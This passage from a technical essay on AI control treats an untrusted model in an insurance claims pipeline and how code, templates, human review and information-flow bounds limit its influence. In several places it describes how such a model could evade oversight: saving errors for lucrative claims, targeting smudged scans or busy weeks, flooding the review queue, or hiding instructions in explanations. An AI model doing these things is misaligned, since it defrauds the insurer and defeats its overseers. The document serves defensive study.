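With reason codes, the insurer writes a fixed list of explanations, such as "two totals on the form" or "amount hard to read", and the model picks one. With 16 codes, the choice carries at most 4 bits. Willison makes a similar exception in the dual-LLM pattern, allowing the quarantined model's answer through if code has verified that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. The model can no longer write an argument or pass a hidden instruction to another model, but it can still pick a false code. Codes also lose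 detail, especially for unusual claims. A reviewer may see only "other" when a sentence would have explained that the form covers two separate leaks.

Trusted code can write the decision letter from a template, using values it already has. For the burst-pipe claim, the letter would read, "We read the amount on your form as £340. The limit for this type of claim is £600, so we have paid £340." If the template is *h*, the text is *h*(*t*, category, amount, confidence). Two runs with the same trusted inputs *t* and the same checked fields always produce the same letter, so the letter gives the model no influence beyond what it already has through those fields.

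A template also exposes some errors. If the model misreads £340 as £240, the claimant can see the wrong figure and complain, though a claimant whose £340 became £540 has less reason to. The letter can't explain why the model chose one category over another, which is often what a disappointed claimant wants to know. The insurer could add a fixed description of each category, but that would explain the rule and not how the model read the form.

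**Removing the explanation** closes the channel completely. Reviewers may lose little accuracy, since people in the beer-review experiment did about as well with only the classifier's answer and confidence. But the explanations in that experiment were highlighted words, and the confidence values had been recalibrated against known answers. A reviewer with a difficult scan may lose a useful pointer and need longer for each claim. A claimant who receives a payment without a reason loses more, because they can't tell whether to appeal.

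## Human reviewers as the last check

When a claim goes to review, the reviewer's approval endorses the payment. Unlike the checker, the reviewer can read the scan, so review could in principle remove the model's influence over the amount.

People don't always give the same answer, so we can describe a reviewer by a probability. Write *R*(*s*, *u*, *w*) for the chance that the reviewer approves a particular payment, such as £900, where *s* is the case file, *u* is the model's output and *w* is the reviewer's workload. The decision is independent of the model's output if

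for all *s*, *w*, *u*₁ and *u*₂: *R*(*s*, *u*₁, *w*) = *R*(*s*, *u*₂, *w*).

This holds only so far as the reviewer relies on evidence that the model didn't select or write.

| What the reviewer relies on | How the model can still affect the decision |
|---|---|
| The model's amount and explanation | By writing them |
| The part of the scan that the model points to | By choosing the part |
| The whole scan, after seeing the model's amount | By giving the reviewer a figure to start from |
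| The whole scan, with the model's output hidden | Through the number and choice of claims sent for review |

Programmers also show the habit described in the second row. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. Those who had one tended to focus on the parts of the code it pointed to.

### What wrong advice does to experts

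Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The cleanest way to measure it is to give people deliberately wrong advice and see how many follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half, chosen at random, received the model's ordinary advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

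| | Ordinary advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. The trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable to the model's errors, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

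A larger experiment in public administration comes closer to the insurer's situation. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong.

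On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 points. The harm was greatest on easy questions. Caseworkers working alone got at least three quarters of those right, and a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was, as the correlation between its perceived and true accuracy was only 0.04.

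Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check the suggestion only against their own knowledge. But seeing the evidence doesn't always help. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists wrong ratings on 12 of 40 mammograms. With the wrong rating beside the image, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

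Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to reverse a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was right, so experts who received wrong advice gave way to it more than 7% of the time.

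*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* describes three experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, that found no automation bias. But the experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same kind of advice from a human expert. A wrong recommendation can still change the decisions of people who follow both equally. The insurer needs to know whether the advice changes the reviewer's decision, whatever the reviewer thinks of its source.

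### Approval rates

Coding agents give reviewers far more to approve than an insurer would. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. They reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to fatigue.

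A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most commands are safe. If 3% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the dangerous commands.

To distinguish these cases, someone has to plant an error and count how often people catch it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

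| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers, early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with its automated check. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below what many approval schemes assume. The tests of PRUDENTIA, for example, assumed that the person always answers correctly.

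The automated check did much better, but it is itself a model and may share the first one's mistakes.

### Whether human oversight corrects errors or excuses them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight they're expected to do. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system, and the reviewer may take the blame when the algorithm fails. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to put that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

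In an experiment at the European Commission's research centre, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some saw recommendations from an AI that used gender and nationality, and others from one that didn't. The researchers told each group which kind of AI it had. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

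Reviewers who often override a system may still not be correcting its mistakes. According to a conference summary of the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the advice 55% of the time, little more than the 50% expected from a coin toss between two applicants. But their disagreements weren't concentrated on the bad advice. Judges have shown a similar pattern with risk scores. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of Virginia, which gave judges a score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges departed from the score to be more lenient with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants, and the overall incarceration rate didn't fall.

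Defenders of human review can cite measured gains from AI assistance. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers scored 21 points higher on average with a chatbot than without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own view. Nielsen and colleagues found that AI highlighting let 206 law students finish a task about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality.

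These gains show that people work better with good advice, not that they catch bad advice. The law students saw no deliberately wrong highlighting. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. The caseworkers who saw the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, were right 57% of the time on average, so their review added little or no accuracy.

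We can use the caseworkers' results to see how both sides can be right. On the 35 questions, a correct suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one took away 18. If a share *p* of suggestions is correct, the average change is

35*p* − 18(1 − *p*),

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 34%. Even a poor chatbot therefore helps on average, if its errors fall at random. But an untrusted model can save its errors for the claims where they pay best. The insurer would then measure a gain from the partnership and still lose money on exactly the claims that review was meant to protect.

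Human review has worked better when reviewers know the work and have their own information to check against. Green cites one such case, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's erroneous scores. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. However, the trials of physicians and caseworkers show that expertise alone isn't enough.

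Independent knowledge also exposed errors in two American courts. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings containing invented quotations and misstated case outcomes after the litigants, who knew their own cases, pointed out the errors.

For the claims pipeline, Green's criticism is strongest if the reviewer sees a form for only a few seconds, beside an amount presented as certain, and the insurer never measures how many errors get through. It is weakest if the reviewer has the time and means to call the plumber and can refuse the payment without having to justify the refusal to a manager.

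### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that the Act defines by use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, whoever supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
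- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

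None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

A duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest safeguard. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had far more preparation than an on-screen warning provides, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for placing the duty mainly on the company that provides the system, although the bias also depends on how the work is designed and the setting. An insurer that employs reviewers controls their caseload, their targets and what they see first.

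### Designs for review

The reviewer can read the scan and enter an amount before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. But the advice can still change their answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, advice moved experts across the 25% line 67 times after they had made a first judgment, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. They would have done slightly better to keep their first answers, though more accurate advice could have reversed that result.

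The insurer can program the checker to pay the amount the reviewer entered and never show the model's. The model then can't affect the size of that payment, but the insurer loses its help on those claims, including when it would have caught a reviewer's mistake. As a compromise, the code can compare the two amounts and send any disagreement to another reviewer, who also sees only the scan. The model can then cause extra work, but no reviewer sees its amount.

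**Blind second review** extends this to every claim above some value. If each of two reviewers misses 40% of wrong amounts and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same wrong amount 16% of the time. Their mistakes are not independent if both read the same persuasive explanation, or if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the claim. Even with the model's output hidden, two people can misread the same smudged digit, so the true figure will be between 16% and 40%. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches requires separate verification but does not require either person to work without seeing the system's answer.

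Planted errors test whether review is working. The insurer takes claims with known amounts, changes the model's output to a wrong figure and mixes these claims into the normal queue, while code blocks any payment on them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100, the catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends similar audits of officials, along with records of how quickly each one approves cases and how often they override the system. Those records can expose someone who approves a ten-page file in four seconds, but only planted errors show whether a slower colleague notices mistakes. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted claims, and some of the errors should be subtle, since an untrusted model would avoid obvious ones.

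Limits on caseload have some experimental support. After 50 prompts, the testers in Anthropic's study caught less than a third as many dangerous commands as they did early on. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts give way to wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. The insurer's code should enforce the limit, because the model can raise the workload by reporting low confidence. Claims over the limit have to wait until the next day. If the insurer approved them automatically, the model could escape review by overloading the queue.

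### Estimating the influence that remains

An insurer that shows reviewers the model's output can measure how much that output changes their decisions. The method is to give matched reviewers the same claims with different outputs:

1. Choose 100 old claims for which the insurer has established the right amount.
2. Write two outputs for each claim, one with the right amount and one with an inflated amount, each with a suitable explanation.
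3. Show each claim to two reviewers with similar experience and workloads, and decide at random who sees which output.
4. Compare how often the two groups approve an overpayment.

Suppose reviewers approve an overpayment on 2 of the 100 claims when they see the right amount, and on 30 when they see the inflated one. The estimated influence is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 37. Reviewers who ignored the model would show no difference beyond chance. The test takes 200 reviews, a fifth of the yearly capacity of a team that can handle 1,000. If the same three people do them all, the result may not hold for their replacements.

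The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues is similar. On the same questions, caseworkers were more than 50 points more accurate with a correct suggestion than with a wrong one. Their control group makes it possible to separate the benefit of correct suggestions from the harm of wrong ones. The insurer could do the same by adding a third group that sees only the scan.

However carefully the insurer runs this test, it doesn't give a worst-case bound. For a given claim and workload, the most the model could change the reviewer's decision is

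the maximum over all *u*₁ and *u*₂ of |*R*(*s*, *u*₁, *w*) − *R*(*s*, *u*₂, *w*)|.

The test includes only two outputs per claim, and an untested explanation might persuade more reviewers. Apart from sampling error, the measured difference is therefore a lower bound on the largest difference the model's output could make. Testing more explanations can raise the estimate but can't cover every paragraph a model could write.

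Reviewers are also worse at checking some claims than the average indicates. Suppose 75 of the test scans were clear and 25 were smudged, and 12 of the 30 overpayments were on clear scans and 18 on smudged ones. A model that inflated only smudged claims would succeed 72% of the time. It could succeed even more often if it learned which reviewer works on Fridays or waited for a week when the queue was long.

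Reviewers' behavior can also change. They may be more careful during a test, or come to trust the model after a year in which it was nearly always right. For a worst-case analysis, the insurer should therefore assume that a reviewer who sees the model's output might approve any payment the system allows. To set a firm limit on the loss, the insurer has to enforce it in code, including on claims a person has approved.

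## Measuring and bounding influence in bits, probability and money

An insurer that enforces its limits in code still has to choose what to limit. Neither taint labels nor noninterference shows how much a model influences a payment. Researchers have measured influence in bits, in money and in the probability of a bad event, and the same designs can rank differently depending on the measure.

### Contamination and suppression

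Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, distinguish two kinds of damage to a trusted output. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that gets into the output, and suppression is the amount of correct information that doesn't. The 2014 journal version lists three measures because it separates suppression in a communication channel from suppression in a program.

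The definitions rest on entropy. The entropy *H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about *X* in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits of that uncertainty that disappear when someone learns *Y*. Write *T* for the trusted inputs, *U* for the untrusted inputs and *O* for the trusted output. Then

contamination = *I*(*U*; *O* | *T*),

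where "| *T*" means that the observer already knows the trusted inputs. For example, let *t* and *u* be single bits, and let the program output *t* xor *u*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows *t* and sees the output can work out *u*. If *u* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the contamination is 1 bit.

For suppression in a program, write *S* for the output that a correct program would give:

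suppression = *H*(*S* | *O*),

which is the uncertainty about the right output that remains after someone has seen the actual one. Suppose a program should add up ten random bits but skips the first. Its total says nothing about the skipped bit, so the suppression is 1 bit. If the program instead adds all ten and then an eleventh bit that an attacker sets at random, the suppression is about 0.93 bits. It falls just short of 1 because a total of 0 or 11 gives away every bit.

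A program can have either kind of damage without the other. In this table the correct output is *t*, and all the bits are random.

| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs both *t* and *u* | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Outputs *t* xor a random bit of its own | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Outputs *t* xor *u* | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Clarkson and Schneider also separate the suppression an attacker controls from the suppression that would happen anyway. They take the most suppression the attacker's choices could cause and subtract the least. An insurer could use the same subtraction to separate losses the model can cause from losses due to smudged scans.

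Neither measure shows how much money is lost, though. Suppose the right payment is £150 on half the claims and £340 on the other half, and the model gets £900 paid on all of them. The contamination is zero because the model's output never varies, so an observer has nothing to learn about it. The suppression is 1 bit. If the model instead adds £100 to every claim, the suppression is zero, because anyone who knows about the addition can subtract it to recover the right figure. This is intentional, since Clarkson and Schneider count an output as complete if a knowledgeable user could reconstruct the correct one. That makes sense for a message, but the bank still pays the extra £100 on each claim.

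### Channel capacity and the count of outcomes

Contamination also depends on how often the model produces each output. For example, the payment line `min(amount, 200)` accepts any whole number from 0 to 999. If the model picks uniformly at random from that range, 80% of payments are £200 and the contamination is 2.25 bits, compared with 7.65 bits if it picks uniformly from 0 to 200.

An untrusted model sets its own frequencies, so the insurer needs the largest contamination that any frequencies could produce. This maximum is the channel capacity. For a deterministic program with its trusted inputs fixed,

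capacity = log₂(number of reachable outcomes).

Because the model's output determines the outcome, the contamination equals the entropy of the outcome, which is at most log₂ *N* for *N* outcomes. The model can reach this maximum by choosing one output that leads to each outcome and producing these outputs equally often. A program with noninterference has only one outcome, so its capacity is 0 bits.

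In the claims pipeline, an automatic payment can be any whole number of pounds from £0 to £900, which makes 901 outcomes. Referral to a reviewer is one more, so the capacity is log₂ 902, or about 9.8 bits a claim. The three fields that the checker reads have 728,008 combinations, or 19.5 bits, so the checker discards about half of those bits. This count includes all referrals as a single outcome and excludes the explanation and the time the model takes. An insurer that posts the explanation to the claimant would also have to count every possible letter.

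Capacity has already helped with over-tainting in ordinary software. Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, studied taint trackers that raise an alarm when network data affects the address a program jumps to next. Such an alarm may mean that an attacker has taken over the program, or that the program used part of a message to pick one of its own routines. With eight routines, the sender has 3 bits of influence, whereas an attacker who can write any 32-bit address has 32. Newsome and colleagues measured this influence on vulnerable network servers, including ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked, and the measurements correctly separated the real attacks from the false alarms.

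They used solvers to do the counting, sometimes exactly and sometimes within narrow probabilistic bounds. Exact counts can be very slow for large programs, so Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, ask an easier question: does the program have more than *N* outcomes? Their work concerns leaked secrets, but the method carries over if the model's output takes the place of the secret. For *N* = 2 it works like this:

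1. Make three copies of the program with the same trusted inputs, and leave the model's output free in each.
2. Assume that the first two copies end differently.
3. Have a model checker, a tool that searches all possible runs, look for a case where the third copy ends differently from both.

If the search finds such a case, the program has at least three outcomes, and the case shows which inputs produce them. If the search is complete and finds nothing, it has at most two. Loops complicate this because the tool unrolls them only a fixed number of times and must separately prove that number was enough.

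Heusser and Malacaria applied the method to four reported leaks in the Linux kernel, in code of 63 to 237 lines. The tool confirmed leaks of at least 6 or 7 bits, taking between 92 seconds and 99 minutes. For three of the four, it also proved that the official patch had closed the leak. The insurer's checker is simpler than this code, but proving in this way that it has at most 902 outcomes would take 903 copies of it, so reading the payment line is quicker.

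### Adding up many decisions

If one decision has *N*₁ reachable outcomes and the next has *N*₂, the two together have at most *N*₁ × *N*₂, so their capacities in bits add. Over 10,000 claims, the insurer's model has about 98,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, of influence on the year's record of payments and referrals.

The sum can overstate the total when decisions overlap. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that reveals selected bits of a fixed untrusted number. A user who asks for the last bit learns 1 bit, and a user who asks for the last two learns 2. A user who makes both requests learns 2 bits, not 3, because the second answer includes the first. The insurer's model makes a new choice for each claim, so the sum is exact for the pipeline.

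A running total can also include the data an agent reads. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents, developed at Amazon, and proposes adding a meter for private data, which has not been built yet. For each kind of data, the meter would record how many bytes the agent has read and how many it has sent out since. The leak can't exceed the smaller total. An agent that reads 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100. The runtime would count private data when the agent reads it because, once the model has mixed it with other data, the output bytes can't be reliably labeled.

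The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about where it came from. Applied to integrity, the same reasoning means a hostile scan can't influence a payment by more bits than the scan contains or the payment can express. A scan may contain a million bytes, so the limit here is the 9.8 bits of the outcome. Metering what the model reads doesn't limit the influence of an untrusted model's own aims, which came from training.

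Small choices can also build up into a result that no single choice could cause. In *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems*, Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa (2017) count the physical states that an attacker can force after a given number of steps. In their example, two draining water tanks share one hose. At each step, the controller fills tank 1 if tank 1's sensor shows a low level, fills tank 2 if only tank 2's sensor does, and shuts the hose if neither does.

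An attacker who falsifies the reading for tank 1 has only two useful values to choose from, low or not low, and so controls 1 bit per step. Always reporting "low" can make tank 1 overflow and tank 2 run dry, even if a single step barely changes either level. Rothstein Morris and colleagues then changed the controller to alternate between the tanks when both seem low. The attacker still controlled 1 bit per step but could no longer empty tank 2.

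### Small-domain endorsement

One way to keep the number of outcomes low is to endorse an untrusted value only if it belongs to a short, fixed list. FIDES can do this through its labels. Costa and colleagues add a type to each label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Suppose the isolated model answers a yes-or-no question about an untrusted email. FIDES constrains the model's output to a valid Boolean and labels the answer as untrusted and of type bool. A policy may let a consequential action depend on this answer because the email can influence the answer by only 1 bit. A free-text answer would have type string, and the policy would not let the action depend on it.

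The limit applies to each answer separately. Joining two bool labels gives bool again, so the label on a combined value doesn't record how many answers went into it. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry 10 bits, so a designer who relies on the type also has to limit the number of questions.

Garby and colleagues build a similar restriction in LLMbda. The programmer writes a fixed list of *n* values, and the program endorses an untrusted value only if it is on the list. Anything else stays labelled U, so a trusted sink rejects it. Garby and colleagues expect each endorsement to pass at most log₂ *n* bits, but they have not yet proved a formal bound.

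A proof would have to count rejection as an outcome, so a list of *n* entries gives *n* + 1 outcomes. If the list has one entry, the model can still decide whether the action happens by matching the entry or not, which is 1 bit of influence. Leaving out rejection would give log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Eisenach and colleagues avoid the extra outcome in a design for reading untrusted web pages. A program gives the page to a temporary agent, which has no access to anything else and must determine whether the page reports a certain kind of bug. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and converts anything else, including a crash or a timeout, to "unclear". The page can therefore influence only which of three outcomes occurs, or about 1.6 bits, as long as the timing carries no further information. Eisenach and colleagues note that a "no" can still be incorrect.

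This technique suits the insurer's category, since a choice among eight options carries at most 3 bits. It does little to limit the payment amount. Garby and colleagues note that such a bound doesn't cover the payment amounts and account numbers in their banking tests, because those values are open-ended. Whole-pound amounts up to £900 form a finite list, but the list contains every payment the insurer might make, so it rules none of them out.

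### Why bits do not measure harm

Suppose a company's code releases a £1 million transfer if a model answers yes. The answer has two possible outcomes, so the model's influence is 1 bit. An explanation with 20 free two-way choices of wording carries 20 bits, but loses the company no money if nobody reads it.

The two measures also diverge in the claims pipeline. The table compares four payment rules on a claim for a £150 loss. Under each rule the model can also send the claim to review.

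| What the checker can pay automatically | Outcomes | Bits | Largest automatic overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any whole pound up to £900 | 902 | 9.8 | £750 |
| Multiples of £100 up to £900 | 11 | 3.5 | £750 |
| Exactly £900 | 2 | 1.0 | £750 |
| Any whole pound up to £200 | 202 | 7.7 | £50 |

Rounding payments to the nearest £100 removes nearly two thirds of the bits of influence but doesn't reduce the insurer's largest possible overpayment. Lowering the cap to £200 removes only about a fifth of the bits but cuts that overpayment by 93%.

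Newsome and colleagues could measure influence in bits because an attacker who wants to hijack a program usually has to hit one particular address out of billions, so an attacker with more values to choose from is more dangerous. Bits are also the right measure for hidden messages, since a Boolean is too small to contain an instruction for another model, but influence over a payment needs a bound in pounds.

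### Worst loss over the reachable outcomes

The simplest such bound is the loss from the worst outcome the model could bring about. Write *R*(*t*) for the set of reachable outcomes and ℓ(*o*, *s*) for the loss when the outcome is *o* and the facts of the claim are *s*. Then

worst loss = the maximum of ℓ(*o*, *s*) over all *o* in *R*(*t*) and all possible *s*.

The maximum has to include *s* because the code doesn't know the facts. The insurer could overpay by at most £900, on a claim for a loss that never happened. Calculating this figure requires no probabilities or theory about the model's goals.

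It is also much easier to verify than a capacity. "No automatic payment exceeds £900" is an invariant, so a solver needs only one copy of the program to check it, instead of the *N* + 1 copies needed to check a limit of *N* outcomes.

The bound assumes that the code enforces the limit and that ℓ includes every loss the insurer cares about. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. If ℓ includes only overpayments, it is zero when a model pays honest claimants £0, even though those claimants lose what the insurer owes them and may sue.

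Worst-case losses add up over repeated decisions, and the total soon becomes too large to be a useful bound. For 10,000 claims it is £9 million, which the insurer would lose only if every claim were false and paid at the maximum. The insurer can lower the bound by having the code track payments and stop automatic ones at, say, £10,000 a day, however many claims arrive. But the code can't tell which payments are wrong, so the model could use up the day's limit on accomplices while honest claimants wait.

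### Weighting influence by loss

The worst-case loss may be far too pessimistic a bound for choices that are usually harmless. Work on leaked secrets offers a better one. *Measuring Information Leakage using Generalized Gain Functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) replaces bits with a gain function *g*, which specifies how much each action is worth to an attacker for each possible secret. The *g*-leakage compares the attacker's expected gain with and without seeing the program's output.

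For integrity, we can put the loss in place of the gain. Let *π*(*s*) be the share of claims with facts *s*, and let ℓ(*o*, *s*) be zero or more. Two averages matter:

- *B*, the largest average loss from any one outcome if the insurer applied it to every claim
- *L*, the average loss if a hostile model picked the worst outcome for each claim

If there are *N* outcomes, then *L* ≤ *N* × *B*. The worst outcome for a claim can't cost more than all *N* outcomes together, and each outcome's cost, averaged over the claims, is at most *B*.

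Suppose the model chooses which of four standard letters the insurer sends after a payment. Each letter would mislead 1% of claimants, costing the insurer £200 each time, and is harmless to everyone else. Sending the same letter to everybody would cost £2 a claim on average, so *B* is £2. Even a model that always picks a misleading letter when there is one can therefore cost the insurer at most £8 a claim on average, although the worst loss on a single claim is £200. The average reaches £8 if no claimant would be misled by more than one of the letters.

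The insurer has to know *B*, which it could estimate by sending letters at random for a while. The estimate assumes that the mix of claims stays stable. If claimants learn that a certain kind of claim attracts a profitable mistake, they will submit more claims of that kind and *B* will rise. The bound helps only when each outcome costs little on average. For the payment itself, *B* is already hundreds of pounds, because paying £900 on every claim would be ruinous, and multiplying it by 902 gives a figure far above the worst loss.

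### Capping likelihood ratios

Another approach compares the untrusted model with a source of choices that the insurer already trusts. Let *Q*(*u*) be the probability that the trusted reference produces an output *u*, and *P*(*u*) the probability when the untrusted model is involved. Suppose that for some factor *k*,

*P*(*u*) ≤ *k* × *Q*(*u*) for every *u*.

Adding this up over all the outputs that lead to a bad event shows that the event becomes at most *k* times as likely. This holds for any bad event, so nobody has to list the disasters in advance. If the reference causes a disaster 0.1% of the time and *k* is 4, the risk is at most 0.4%. Average losses are also at most *k* times as large.

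Taylor (2016) proposed an agent based on this idea in *Quantilizers*. It ranks the actions a reference might take by score, then draws at random from the best-scoring share *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference, so drawing from the top quarter makes an action at most 4 times as likely. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would have no such limit, because the reference might almost never take that action.

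Code can enforce the cap by controlling an untrusted model's options, even though it can't inspect the model's probabilities. The code draws four candidates independently from the reference, and the model picks one. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the probability that the model can pick a bad candidate at all is 1 − 0.999⁴, or just under 0.4%.

The protection covers rare events but does little about common ones. In the roster example, Ana has Saturday free in 60 of the 90 valid rosters, so a single random roster has her working that day 33% of the time. If the code draws four rosters at random and the model picks one that gives her Saturday free whenever there is one, she works on Saturday only when all four put her there, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

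Repetition can increase the model's influence. The model can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of 4 in any one week, but for a pattern over *n* weeks the factor can grow to 4ⁿ. Ana's chance of having every Saturday free for a year is less than one in a billion with random rosters, but about 52% with a model choosing from four candidates each week. The expected number of separate bad events still grows by at most a factor of 4. If the reference would cause 10 in 10,000 decisions, the model can raise the expected number to at most 40.

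The method also needs a trusted reference with a known risk. About 3,000 reference decisions without a disaster would support a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, if conditions don't change. For rosters the reference is simple code, but for payments it would have to read the scan and usually find the right amount. An insurer that trusted a reference that could do this would have little need for the model.

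### What survives a human reviewer

These bounds can still hold when a reviewer makes the final decision, because they don't depend on how the reviewer thinks.

| Bound | What it needs in order to hold after review |
|---|---|
| Channel capacity | Code fixes the list of possible final outcomes |
| Worst loss | Code caps the payments that reviewers approve |
| Loss-weighted bound | Code fixes the list, and the loss depends only on the outcome and the facts of the claim |
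| Likelihood-ratio cap | The cap covers everything the model sends to the reviewer |

Suppose a reviewer can pay any whole number of pounds from £0 to £900. If the insurer's records distinguish automatic payments from reviewed ones, there are 901 possible outcomes of each kind, or 1,802 in all, which gives a capacity of 10.8 bits. A 500-character explanation could carry more than 2,000 bits to the reviewer, but the outcome can carry no more than 10.8 of them.

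The worst loss depends on whether the cap also applies to payments that reviewers approve. If reviewers can approve exceptional payments of £5,000, the worst loss is £5,000, however rarely they do so. Like capacity, the loss-weighted bound can be extended to include human review by using the final outcomes instead of the automatic ones.

The likelihood-ratio cap survives without a limit on the outcomes. Multiplying both sides of the cap by *R*(*s*, *u*, *w*), the reviewer's chance of approving a particular payment, and adding over all *u* gives

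∑ *P*(*u*) *R*(*s*, *u*, *w*) ≤ *k* × ∑ *Q*(*u*) *R*(*s*, *u*, *w*).

If reviewers would wrongly approve the payment 0.1% of the time when shown the reference's output, they will do so at most 0.4% of the time when the model picks from four candidates. This bound holds however careful the reviewers are. It no longer holds if the model can add a paragraph of its own, because the reviewer then sees text that the reference might never have produced. The bound also assumes a fixed workload, so the insurer has to stop the model from flooding the queue.

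All four bounds cover only the losses the insurer counted. A reviewer who believes a false explanation might phone the claimant and disclose private details, or change a bank account in another system. Eisenach and colleagues exclude this kind of influence from their guarantees because their runtime's permissions don't control what a person does after reading the model's text.

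## A worked audit of the example pipeline

To find out which limits its code needs, the insurer can audit the pipeline in six steps:

1. List the trusted sinks.
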